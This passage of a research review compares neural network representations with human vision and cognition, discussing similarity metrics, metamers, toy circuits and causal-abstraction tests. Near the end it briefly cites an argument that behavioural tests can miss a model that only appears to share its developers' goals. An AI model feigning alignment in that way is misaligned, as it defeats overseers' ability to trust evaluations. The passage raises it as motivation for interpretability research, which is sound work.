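| Average of 20 networks | 43.2 | 49.4 | 55.7 | 55.5 |

Fitting a full matrix narrows the gap between the best and worst networks from 16.8 points to 8.9. Fitting moves all the representations towards the same human pattern and removes some of the differences that could distinguish them. The networks that changed most during fitting were also the hardest to identify from their own answers.

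Less flexible fits made it easier to identify the right model but predicted human answers less accurately. Accuracy did not fall steadily as flexibility decreased, however. A map to 30 dimensions predicted human answers as well as the full matrix did, although for VGG19 it has about 120,000 weights instead of nearly 17 million.

Identifying the right model among 20 candidates almost 80% of the time is still far better than guessing, so very large datasets do contain useful evidence about representations. Avitan and Golan point out that real studies face a harder problem because human vision is not among the candidates. The best-fitting network is then only the least wrong one, and it may rank first because of how well it adapts.

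Avitan and Golan suggest using images on which the models disagree, as researchers have done with distortions designed to separate models. Simulations in *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) support this. Across three families of stimuli, sets chosen to make models disagree identified the model that produced the answers more often than random sets did.

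### Do more capable models answer more like people?

These differences might disappear as models improve. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) compared 45 models with people. Fifteen were image networks such as CLIP and DINOv2, and 30 were multimodal models that answer questions in words, including versions of GPT-5, Claude and Gemini. The tasks tested how people group what they see. One was to identify the object shown in a black silhouette, one was to count the colour groups in a scatterplot, and two were to pick the odd one out among colours or THINGS photographs.

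For the silhouettes, Athreya and Malladi measured whether models made errors on the same images as people. Two observers who are each right on most images will often agree by chance, so the measure corrects for this:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the share of images that the model and the person both get right or both get wrong, and c_exp is the share expected if their errors were independent. If a model is right on 80% of images and a person on 70%, they would agree on 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% by chance. If they agree on 81%, κ is 0.5.

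The table shows some of the results. For people, κ is the average over all pairs of the ten observers, and the last column shows how often the most common human choice was the same in a retest. A model that always chose the same position would score 39% in that column.

| | Silhouette accuracy (%) | κ | Agreement on THINGS photographs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.9 | 0.489 | 86.3 |
| CLIP | 75.0 | 0.453 | 49.8 |
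| SigLIP | 83.8 | 0.365 | 45.6 |
| GPT-5 | 78.5 | 0.470 | 53.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.5 | 0.536 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.2 | 0.510 | 56.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.5 | 0.589 | 40.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.7 | 0.389 | 47.6 |

Of the 45 models, 34 named the silhouettes more accurately than people did, but only four of those 34 made errors as consistent with people's errors as people's are with each other's. The paper's title overstates this, though, because across all the models, greater accuracy went with slightly more human-like errors (a rank correlation of 0.38). Accuracy is therefore a weak but positive sign of human-likeness.

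Newer versions did not consistently match people better than older ones. Claude Opus 4.8 had a much lower κ than Opus 4.6, and GPT-5.4 agreed with people on the THINGS photographs less often than GPT-5 did. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 made some of the most human-like errors on silhouettes but were barely above the level of position guessing on the photographs. So a model can match people on one task but not on another, even when both involve recognisable objects.

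With only 80 silhouettes, small differences in κ are uncertain. κ will also become less informative as models improve, because a model that made no errors would share none with people and so would have a κ of 0. This does not seem to explain the present results, since the most accurate model, GPT-5.4 Pro, had a κ of 0.493 with an accuracy of 85.1%. But even a high κ shows only that a model and people tend to get the same silhouettes wrong, possibly for different reasons.

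### Do capable models converge on one representation?

Huh and colleagues proposed a more optimistic view in 2024, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. They based it partly on evidence that the representations of networks trained on images and networks trained on text become more alike as the networks grow. If the hypothesis is right and human perception uses the same representation, more capable models should develop it without training on human judgments.

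In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argue that part of this evidence comes from how researchers measure similarity. Larger networks usually have more activations per stage. When there are many activations and few test images, some common measures show similarity even between unrelated representations. Larger networks also tend to have more stages. Researchers often compare every stage of one network with every stage of another and report the best match, which is higher by chance when there are more pairs.

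To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the pairing between images and texts, so that any remaining similarity is due to chance. They repeat this many times and find the score τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. If s is the real score and 1 is a perfect match, the corrected score is

s_cal = max((s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0)

If τ is 0.5, a raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2 and a raw score of 0.4 becomes 0. When researchers report the best match over many stages, they also use the best match in each shuffle to compute the correction.

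The correction was applied to 204 pairs of image and language networks, using 1,024 images with matching text. It reduced the correlation between the language networks' capability and linear CKA, a measure of overall similarity, from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, another overall measure, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39.

Measures based on neighbours hardly changed. One of these counts how many of each item's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both networks. Unrelated networks of any size would share only about 1% of them (10 out of 1,023). This measure's correlation with capability stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks are increasingly alike in which items are close together, but not in how close those items are.

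*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the measures that kept their trend differ from those that lost it in two ways: they use only nearby items, and they ignore exact distances. Either difference could explain the result, so the paper tests the two separately.

Even if the agreement about neighbours is real, the networks could still differ in the ways described above. Two networks can place a lemon next to a banana for different reasons, one because both are food and the other because both are yellow. Neighbour measures also depend on which images researchers include, and a set of 1,024 ordinary images would not reveal unrecognisable metamers. Gröger and colleagues compared networks only with each other, so their results do not show that networks converge on human perception.

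### From matching answers to matching mechanisms

The same issue arises outside vision, in a dispute about a language model called Centaur. Its developers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on more than ten million human decisions from 160 psychology experiments and presented the result as a candidate for a unified model of human cognition. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) accuse them of an "ascription fallacy", meaning that they treat human-level performance as evidence of human-like computation.

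Da Pelo and colleagues first object that Centaur was trained to reproduce human decisions, so a good match is unsurprising. Their second objection is that many different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. They call a set of such mechanisms a "behavioural equivalence class", whose members are systems rather than stimuli.

They also tested other language models on the two-step task, a standard experiment on how people learn from rewards. Some of these models matched human behaviour about as well as Centaur did, with no special training on the task and only information about how it works. Models without such training also reached high similarity to human brain scans. These results suggest that neither kind of match depends on what Centaur learned from human decisions. However, the comparison models are language models too, so the results don't show that Centaur works differently from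 people. To support that claim, Da Pelo and colleagues use a separate checklist covering how closely a system's structure follows cognitive theories of people, how general it is and how well it performs.

The strongest form of this argument has good replies. Avitan and Golan note that a model is unlikely to predict people well by chance if it hasn't been fitted to human data, so matching behaviour is better evidence when it occurs without fitting. They also note that for some purposes, such as a brain–computer interface, accurate predictions are useful whatever the mechanism. Requiring identical mechanisms would also rule out every model, as Da Pelo and colleagues accept. They conclude that researchers should decide which aspects of a system a model has to reproduce.

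Daube and colleagues suggest first identifying the features each system uses, then asking where and how it processes them. If one system recognises a horse by its shape and another by a watermark, there is little point in looking for the same recognition process in both. Even if the features match, the two systems may process them differently.

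## Networks that match in output or representation but differ inside

The steps of a network with only a few weights are easy to calculate by hand, whereas nobody can write out every step of human vision. Such small networks therefore show exactly how much two systems can have in common while working differently.

### Three small cases

One example network takes three numbers, x₁, x₂ and x₃. Two hidden units between the input and the output carry x₁ and x₂ unchanged, and the output adds them. In matrix form, the output is W₂W₁x, where W₁ has the rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and W₂ = (1, 1).

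If we replace W₁ with AW₁ and W₂ with W₂A⁻¹, where A multiplies the first hidden unit by 10 and the second by 0.1, every input still gives the same output. The hidden units now carry 10x₁ and 0.1x₂, and the output weights become 0.1 and 10, which cancels the scaling. The hidden stage also keeps the same metamers, because in both versions two inputs match there if and only if they have the same x₁ and x₂. But distances at the hidden stage change, for example those between the inputs p = (0, 0, 0), q = (1, 0, 0) and r = (0, 2, 0).

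| Pair of inputs | Distance, original network | Distance, rescaled network |
|---|---|---|
| p and q | 1 | 10 |
| p and r | 2 | 0.2 |
| q and r | 2.24 | 10.00 |

The odd one out by distance is r in the original network and q in the rescaled one. The two networks have the same equivalence classes at every stage but different similarity structures, as do the two-receptor eyes A and B described earlier. Whether the networks also differ in mechanism is debatable. Both carry two numbers forward and add them, and only the scale differs, so a large change in similarity structure can accompany a trivial change in mechanism.

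The next case adds a third hidden unit to the original network. The unit takes x₃ as input and has an outgoing weight of zero, so the outputs stay the same. But the hidden metamers disappear. The inputs (1, 2, 0) and (1, 2, 9) used to match at the hidden stage, and now no two different inputs do. A metamer test at that stage would therefore distinguish two networks that always give the same outputs. Recognisable metamers at an intermediate stage may likewise depend on information that the network never uses.

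The last case is exclusive-or, a function of two binary inputs that outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The either/both circuit has one unit that turns on when at least one input is 1 and another that turns on when both are. It outputs 1 when the first unit is on and the second is off. The left/right circuit has one unit that turns on when only the left input is 1 and another that turns on when only the right input is 1. It outputs 1 when either unit is on.

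| Input (left, right) | Hidden stage, either/both | Hidden stage, left/right | Output of both circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 |

No test of outputs can tell these circuits apart, but their hidden stages group the inputs differently. The either/both circuit's hidden stage records the difference between none and both but does not record which input was on. The left/right circuit's does the opposite. This time the difference in mechanism is real, and it affects how the circuits break. If the "both" unit got stuck at 0, the either/both circuit would give the wrong answer for (1, 1). If the "only left" unit got stuck at 0, the left/right circuit would give the wrong answer for (1, 0). Neither error could be predicted from the outputs of the intact circuits alone.

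### When a shared function fixes the representation

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, work out how much the hidden stage can vary in linear networks like the first example. Any invertible matrix can replace A, so every such network belongs to an infinite family with the same outputs. Braun and colleagues divide the networks with the smallest possible training error into four overlapping types. In the table, "size" means the sum of the squared entries, and the similarity matrix contains the dot product of the hidden activations for every pair of training inputs.

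| Type of solution | What it minimises besides the error | Similarity matrix at the hidden stage |
|---|---|---|
| General | Nothing | Almost unconstrained |
| Least-squares | Size of the overall map W₂W₁ | Almost unconstrained |
| Minimum representation-norm | Size of the hidden activations plus size of W₂ | Determined by the training data |
| Minimum weight-norm | Size of W₁ plus size of W₂ | Determined by the training data |

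All least-squares solutions for a given dataset compute the same function, even on new inputs, but their representations can look like almost anything. In one demonstration, the hidden activations for a set of items form the shape of an elephant, yet the network still assigns every item to its correct place in a hierarchy of categories. For the two minimum-norm types, the hidden activations for the training inputs can differ only by a rotation or reflection, which leaves all the similarities unchanged.

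In the adding network, the squared weights sum to 4 in the original version and to about 200 after the rescaling. The smallest possible total is about 2.83, which a network reaches if one hidden unit computes 0.84(x₁ + x₂) and has an output weight of 1.19. This network adds x₁ and x₂ at the hidden stage, so (3, 5, 0) and (4, 4, 0) are metamers there as well as at the output. The same holds for every minimum weight-norm solution. In these networks, the output classes can be used to identify the hidden classes, but only because W₁ discards everything that does not affect the output.

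Noise in a network's weights could favour these smaller solutions. The hidden activation multiplies any error in an output weight, and the output weight multiplies any error in the weights leading to that hidden unit, so large activations and output weights make the output more sensitive to errors. For the input (1, 1, 0), small independent errors in all the weights disturb the rescaled network's output about seven times as much as the original's. Braun and colleagues prove that only minimum representation-norm solutions minimise the expected error under this kind of noise. Input noise doesn't favour them, because the extra error it causes depends only on the overall map W₂W₁, which networks with different hidden stages can share. Good performance on a second dataset doesn't constrain the hidden stage either. Braun and colleagues suggest that brains and artificial networks may have similar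 representations because both benefit from tolerating errors in their connections, since computing the same function would not by itself explain the similarity.

The proofs cover only linear networks with one hidden stage. To test whether nonlinear networks can also change internally while giving the same output, Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits from the standard MNIST dataset. They then altered its weights until its hidden activations for 1,024 images together resembled a picture of two elephants, without changing its predicted label for any training image. They also rescaled units, duplicated them or added idle ones in ways that preserved every output exactly. All three changes made the networks more sensitive to noise in the weights.

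Braun and colleagues had to construct these networks deliberately. Before they altered the networks, ordinary training from small initial weights had produced a representation that reflected the digit classes. The theory shows that networks can compute the same function with different representations, but not how often this happens in networks that people train in practice.

### Two scores for comparing representations

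Researchers rarely have the weights of both systems, and never have them for a brain, so they compare activations. For each system, representational similarity analysis (RSA) calculates the distance between the activation patterns for every pair of stimuli in a set. The score is the correlation between the two systems' lists of distances. Many researchers use a rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the distances.

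Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses the activations more directly. Let X and Y be the activations of two systems, with one row per stimulus and one column per unit, after subtracting each unit's average. The linear version is

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A score of 1 means that the two representations are the same apart from rotation, reflection and uniform scaling.

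For the inputs p, q and r, the original and rescaled adding networks have an RSA score of 0.5 and a CKA of 0.46, although they compute the same function in almost the same way. The scores can also be high when the individual units do different things. Both scores are exactly 1 for the two-receptor eyes A and C, because eye C computes a sum and a difference, which only rotates, reflects and uniformly stretches eye A's representation.

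Braun and colleagues tested how such scores relate to function. They took random walks through each type of solution, changing the weights step by step without changing the network's answers. When a comparison involved a least-squares solution, the RSA score fluctuated unpredictably, even if both networks computed the same function. It stayed constant between networks of the two minimum-norm types. Another common score, which measures how well linear regression predicts one network's activations from another's, depended more on the type of solution than on whether the functions matched. A decoder fitted to the hidden activations at the start of a walk also soon stopped working. A person's description of what each hidden unit stands for could become wrong in the same way while the network's behaviour stayed the same.

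### Matched scores and different internal organisation

Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, deliberately changed how a network's units divide up their work and checked whether the similarity scores registered it. Their network recognises MNIST digits with two convolutional stages, which give 800 activations, and a final stage that turns these into ten scores. They labelled each of the 800 units by its preferred digit, the one that activates it most on average. An additional loss then rewarded units with the same preferred digit for responding alike across images, and units with different preferences for responding differently. The total loss was

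L = L_task + λL_cluster

where L_task penalises wrong digits and λ sets the strength of the clustering. Bertram and colleagues trained 20 networks from different random starts with λ = 0 and 20 with λ = 10.

RSA and CKA treat each stimulus as a point whose position depends on how all the units respond to it. To describe the networks' internal organisation, Bertram and colleagues instead treated each unit as a point whose position depends on how it responds to all the stimuli, so units with similar responses lie close together. They compared the shapes of these clouds of units with the Gromov–Wasserstein distance, which matches the points of one cloud to those of another so that the distances within the clouds agree as closely as possible, then measures the remaining mismatch. They converted this distance into a similarity score, with 1 for identical shapes.

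| Measure | Baseline (λ = 0) | Clustered (λ = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Gromov–Wasserstein similarity | 0.958 | 0.502 |
| Attribution entropy, 800 units | 5.919 | 5.756 |
| Attribution overlap between digits | 0.463 | 0.407 |
| Accuracy on strongly blurred digits | 0.318 | 0.282 |

The first three rows give similarity to the baseline. Neither RSA nor CKA changed significantly, but all the other measures did. Attribution estimates each unit's contribution to a digit's score by multiplying the unit's activation by the effect that a small change in that activation would have on the score. Lower entropy means that fewer units account for most of the contribution, and lower overlap means that different digits depend on more separate sets of units. The clustered networks had more specialised pathways, which RSA and CKA did not detect.

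Bertram and colleagues use "functional alignment" to mean a match in how the units are organised internally, which is almost the reverse of its meaning here. They call a match in what the population does as a whole "behavioral alignment".

The study shows that the scores can miss a change in organisation, but the change may not matter much. The drop in Gromov–Wasserstein similarity mostly confirms that the clustering loss worked, since the loss directly trained the units to cluster. The other differences are smaller. The entropies correspond to an even spread over about 372 units in the baseline and 316 in the clustered networks. The difference in accuracy on blurred digits was significant when Bertram and colleagues averaged over the strongest levels of blur, but not at any single level. The clustered networks were also slightly less accurate on clear digits (98.3% against 98.6%), so the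 networks' behaviour did not match perfectly either.

RSA and CKA are also somewhat sensitive to clustering. In a sweep of λ, RSA fell from 1 for the unclustered network to 0.968 at λ = 10 and 0.897 at λ = 50. The effect at λ = 10 may be too small to distinguish from the differences between random starts. This is a workshop paper about one small network, and Bertram and colleagues acknowledge that the clustering loss also sharpened the units' responses, which could account for some of the other changes. They have not yet checked Gromov–Wasserstein similarity against known differences in circuits.

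Recordings from animals show a similar pattern. Two samples of about 100 neurons from a mouse retina reproduced the similarity structure of all 1,139 neurons almost equally well. The sample spread across the whole cloud of neurons had an RSA score of 0.89. The sample drawn from ten tight groups scored 0.95, although it left out whole regions of the cloud, and with them many of the retina's cell types. A model could therefore score well against a retina while lacking much of what the retina contains.

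### Adding stages and stimuli

Many mechanisms can produce the same score, but researchers can rule some out by combining tests. Comparing a hidden stage as well as the output distinguishes the two exclusive-or circuits. More varied stimuli also help. If every test input had x₃ = x₂, a network that added x₁ and x₃ would give the same outputs as the original network, which adds x₁ and x₂. The input (1, 2, 5) distinguishes them because the original gives 3 and the other gives 6. Turning the faces in the experiment by Daube and colleagues distinguished the pixel-based model in much the same way.

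*Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather, Khosla and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model's representations should be as close to a brain's as brains are to each other. Turing's original test concerned only whether a machine's behaviour could pass for a person's. The new test adds internal representations, and a model of a whole organism has to pass on both.

Suppose Xᵢ is the activity recorded from animal or person i, X_m is the model's activity for the same stimuli, and M is a chosen measure of distance. The test compares two sets of distances:

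Δ_organism = {M(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) for every pair i ≠ j}

Δ_model = {M(X_m, Xᵢ) for every i}

A model passes if a statistical test finds no significant difference between the two sets of distances and the model's are not systematically larger. The measure must correct for noise in the recordings, which would otherwise make every match look worse than it is.

By this standard, some models already do well. Feather and colleagues report that the best models reach about 90% of the consistency between animals for common recordings from the macaque inferior temporal cortex and the mouse visual cortex. Models fall well short for the primate dorsomedial frontal cortex and for human hearing. Feather and colleagues take the high vision scores as a sign that the standard datasets have become too easy and that researchers need new ones, not that vision is nearly solved. The metamer experiments support this view,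 since networks that predict inferior temporal responses well can still have metamers that people do not recognise.

A small sample could make the test too lenient. With three animals, there are three distances between animals and three between the model and the animals, and a two-sided rank test on six values cannot give a p-value below 0.1. Every model would then pass the statistical part at the 5% level, and only the direct comparison of the distances could rule out a poor one. Feather and colleagues accept that limited data can let too many models pass, and recommend recording more neurons and using more stimuli.

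The result also depends on M. If M is based on RSA or CKA, a model can pass even if its units divide the computation differently from a brain's neurons, as in Bertram and colleagues' experiment. If M uses unrestricted linear regression, it cannot distinguish the original adding network from the rescaled one. Feather and colleagues treat each choice of M as a separate test and advise using several. They describe representational comparison as a test at Marr's algorithmic level, but it tests only part of that level, because two systems can have the same representations at the stages tested and still use different steps to get from one stage to the next.

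### Swapping activations between inputs

Comparing activity does not show which parts of a representation the system uses. To find out, a researcher has to change the activity and observe what happens. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) build a theory of interpretability around such tests in *Causal Abstraction*. They want to know when a simple algorithm that people can follow faithfully describes a network, and their main tool is the interchange intervention.

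A researcher proposes an algorithm and matches each of its variables to a part of the network. The researcher runs the network on a source input and records the activations of one part, then runs it on a different input, the base, with that part held at the recorded values. The researcher makes the same swap in the algorithm and compares its output with the network's. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* measures the algorithm's faithfulness by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps on which the two outputs agree.

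Suppose a researcher thinks that a circuit for exclusive-or uses the either/both method. If the base is (0, 0) and the source is (1, 1), swapping in the source's "at least one" value should change the output from 0 to 1, since "both" stays at 0. The either/both circuit does this. If the circuit actually uses the left/right method and the researcher has mistaken its "only left" unit for "at least one", the swapped value is 0 and the output stays at 0. Across all 16 combinations of base and source, the either/both circuit always matches the predicted output, while the left/right circuit matches it in ten, an accuracy of 62.5%.

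Interchange interventions also give sensible results for the adding networks. Swapping the idle unit never changes the output, which shows that the network does not use it. Swapping x₁ has the same effect in the original and rescaled networks, so by this test they have the same mechanism, even though their distances differ.

In larger networks, a variable may be spread across many units. Distributed alignment search finds a rotation of the activations in which the variable lies along a few directions, then swaps only the components along those directions. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) credits this method with making interchange interventions practical for large language models.

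Interchange interventions can still accept more than one algorithm for the same network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units on exclusive-or. Their exhaustive search found 85 parts of the network that could each compute exclusive-or perfectly alone. They also used interchange interventions to test two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways to match them to the network with perfect accuracy, including some for each algorithm. This can happen because the test does not require the researcher to account for every unit, and a network with spare units offers many places to look for a variable.

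Training such networks on several logical functions at once reduced the number of valid explanations, with a significant decline up to four functions. This supports the idea that richer tasks narrow down the possible mechanisms, but many explanations usually remained. In the experiments that varied network size, fewer than 2% of networks had exactly one valid match between an algorithm and the units.

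More flexible ways of matching an algorithm to a network make the problem worse. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, every network matches every algorithm perfectly if the researcher may use any nonlinear function to translate activations into variables. With such translations, even networks with random weights reached an interchange intervention accuracy of over 80%. Allowing only linear translations avoids this, but the test may then miss a variable that the network represents nonlinearly. High accuracy is therefore good evidence for a mechanism only if the translation is simple and competing algorithms do clearly worse.

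### When matched function is enough

Méloux and colleagues note that an explanation need not be unique if its purpose is to predict or control what a network does. The same is true of matches between networks and people. Someone who only wants to know which label a network will give can treat the original adding network, the rescaled one and the one with the idle unit as interchangeable, because they give the same output for every possible input. The argument that a match in classes helps people predict a model also depends only on the model's responses.

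Internal differences matter when someone changes the network. Engineers often round weights to save memory, and this rounding acts like noise that would harm the rescaled network most. Further training could give the idle unit an outgoing weight, and x₃ would then affect the answers. Internal differences also matter because real evaluations never cover every input. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue for studying internal mechanisms partly because behavioural tests can miss serious problems, such as a model that only appears to share its developers' goals.

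### Why the test is hard to apply to people

Geiger and colleagues note that researchers can measure and manipulate the parts of a network with "perfect precision and accuracy", which nobody can do with a brain. An interchange intervention on a person would require recording chosen neurons while the person looked at one image, then imposing exactly the same activity on those neurons while the person looked at another, without disturbing the rest of the brain. Brain scans pool the activity of too many neurons to provide the recording. Electrodes and magnetic coils stimulate large groups of neurons together, so they cannot reproduce a detailed pattern. The brain's state also changes from moment to moment, whereas a network can process the same input again under identical conditions.

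Experimenters can instead swap parts of the stimulus, for example by giving one face the jaw of another and asking people who it is. This tests which features people use, but not at which stage or in what order they use them. Researchers can also use interchange interventions to test whether a network implements an algorithm that psychologists have proposed for people. A positive result would establish the mechanism much more firmly for the network than for people, because the evidence that people use the algorithm would still come mostly from their behaviour.
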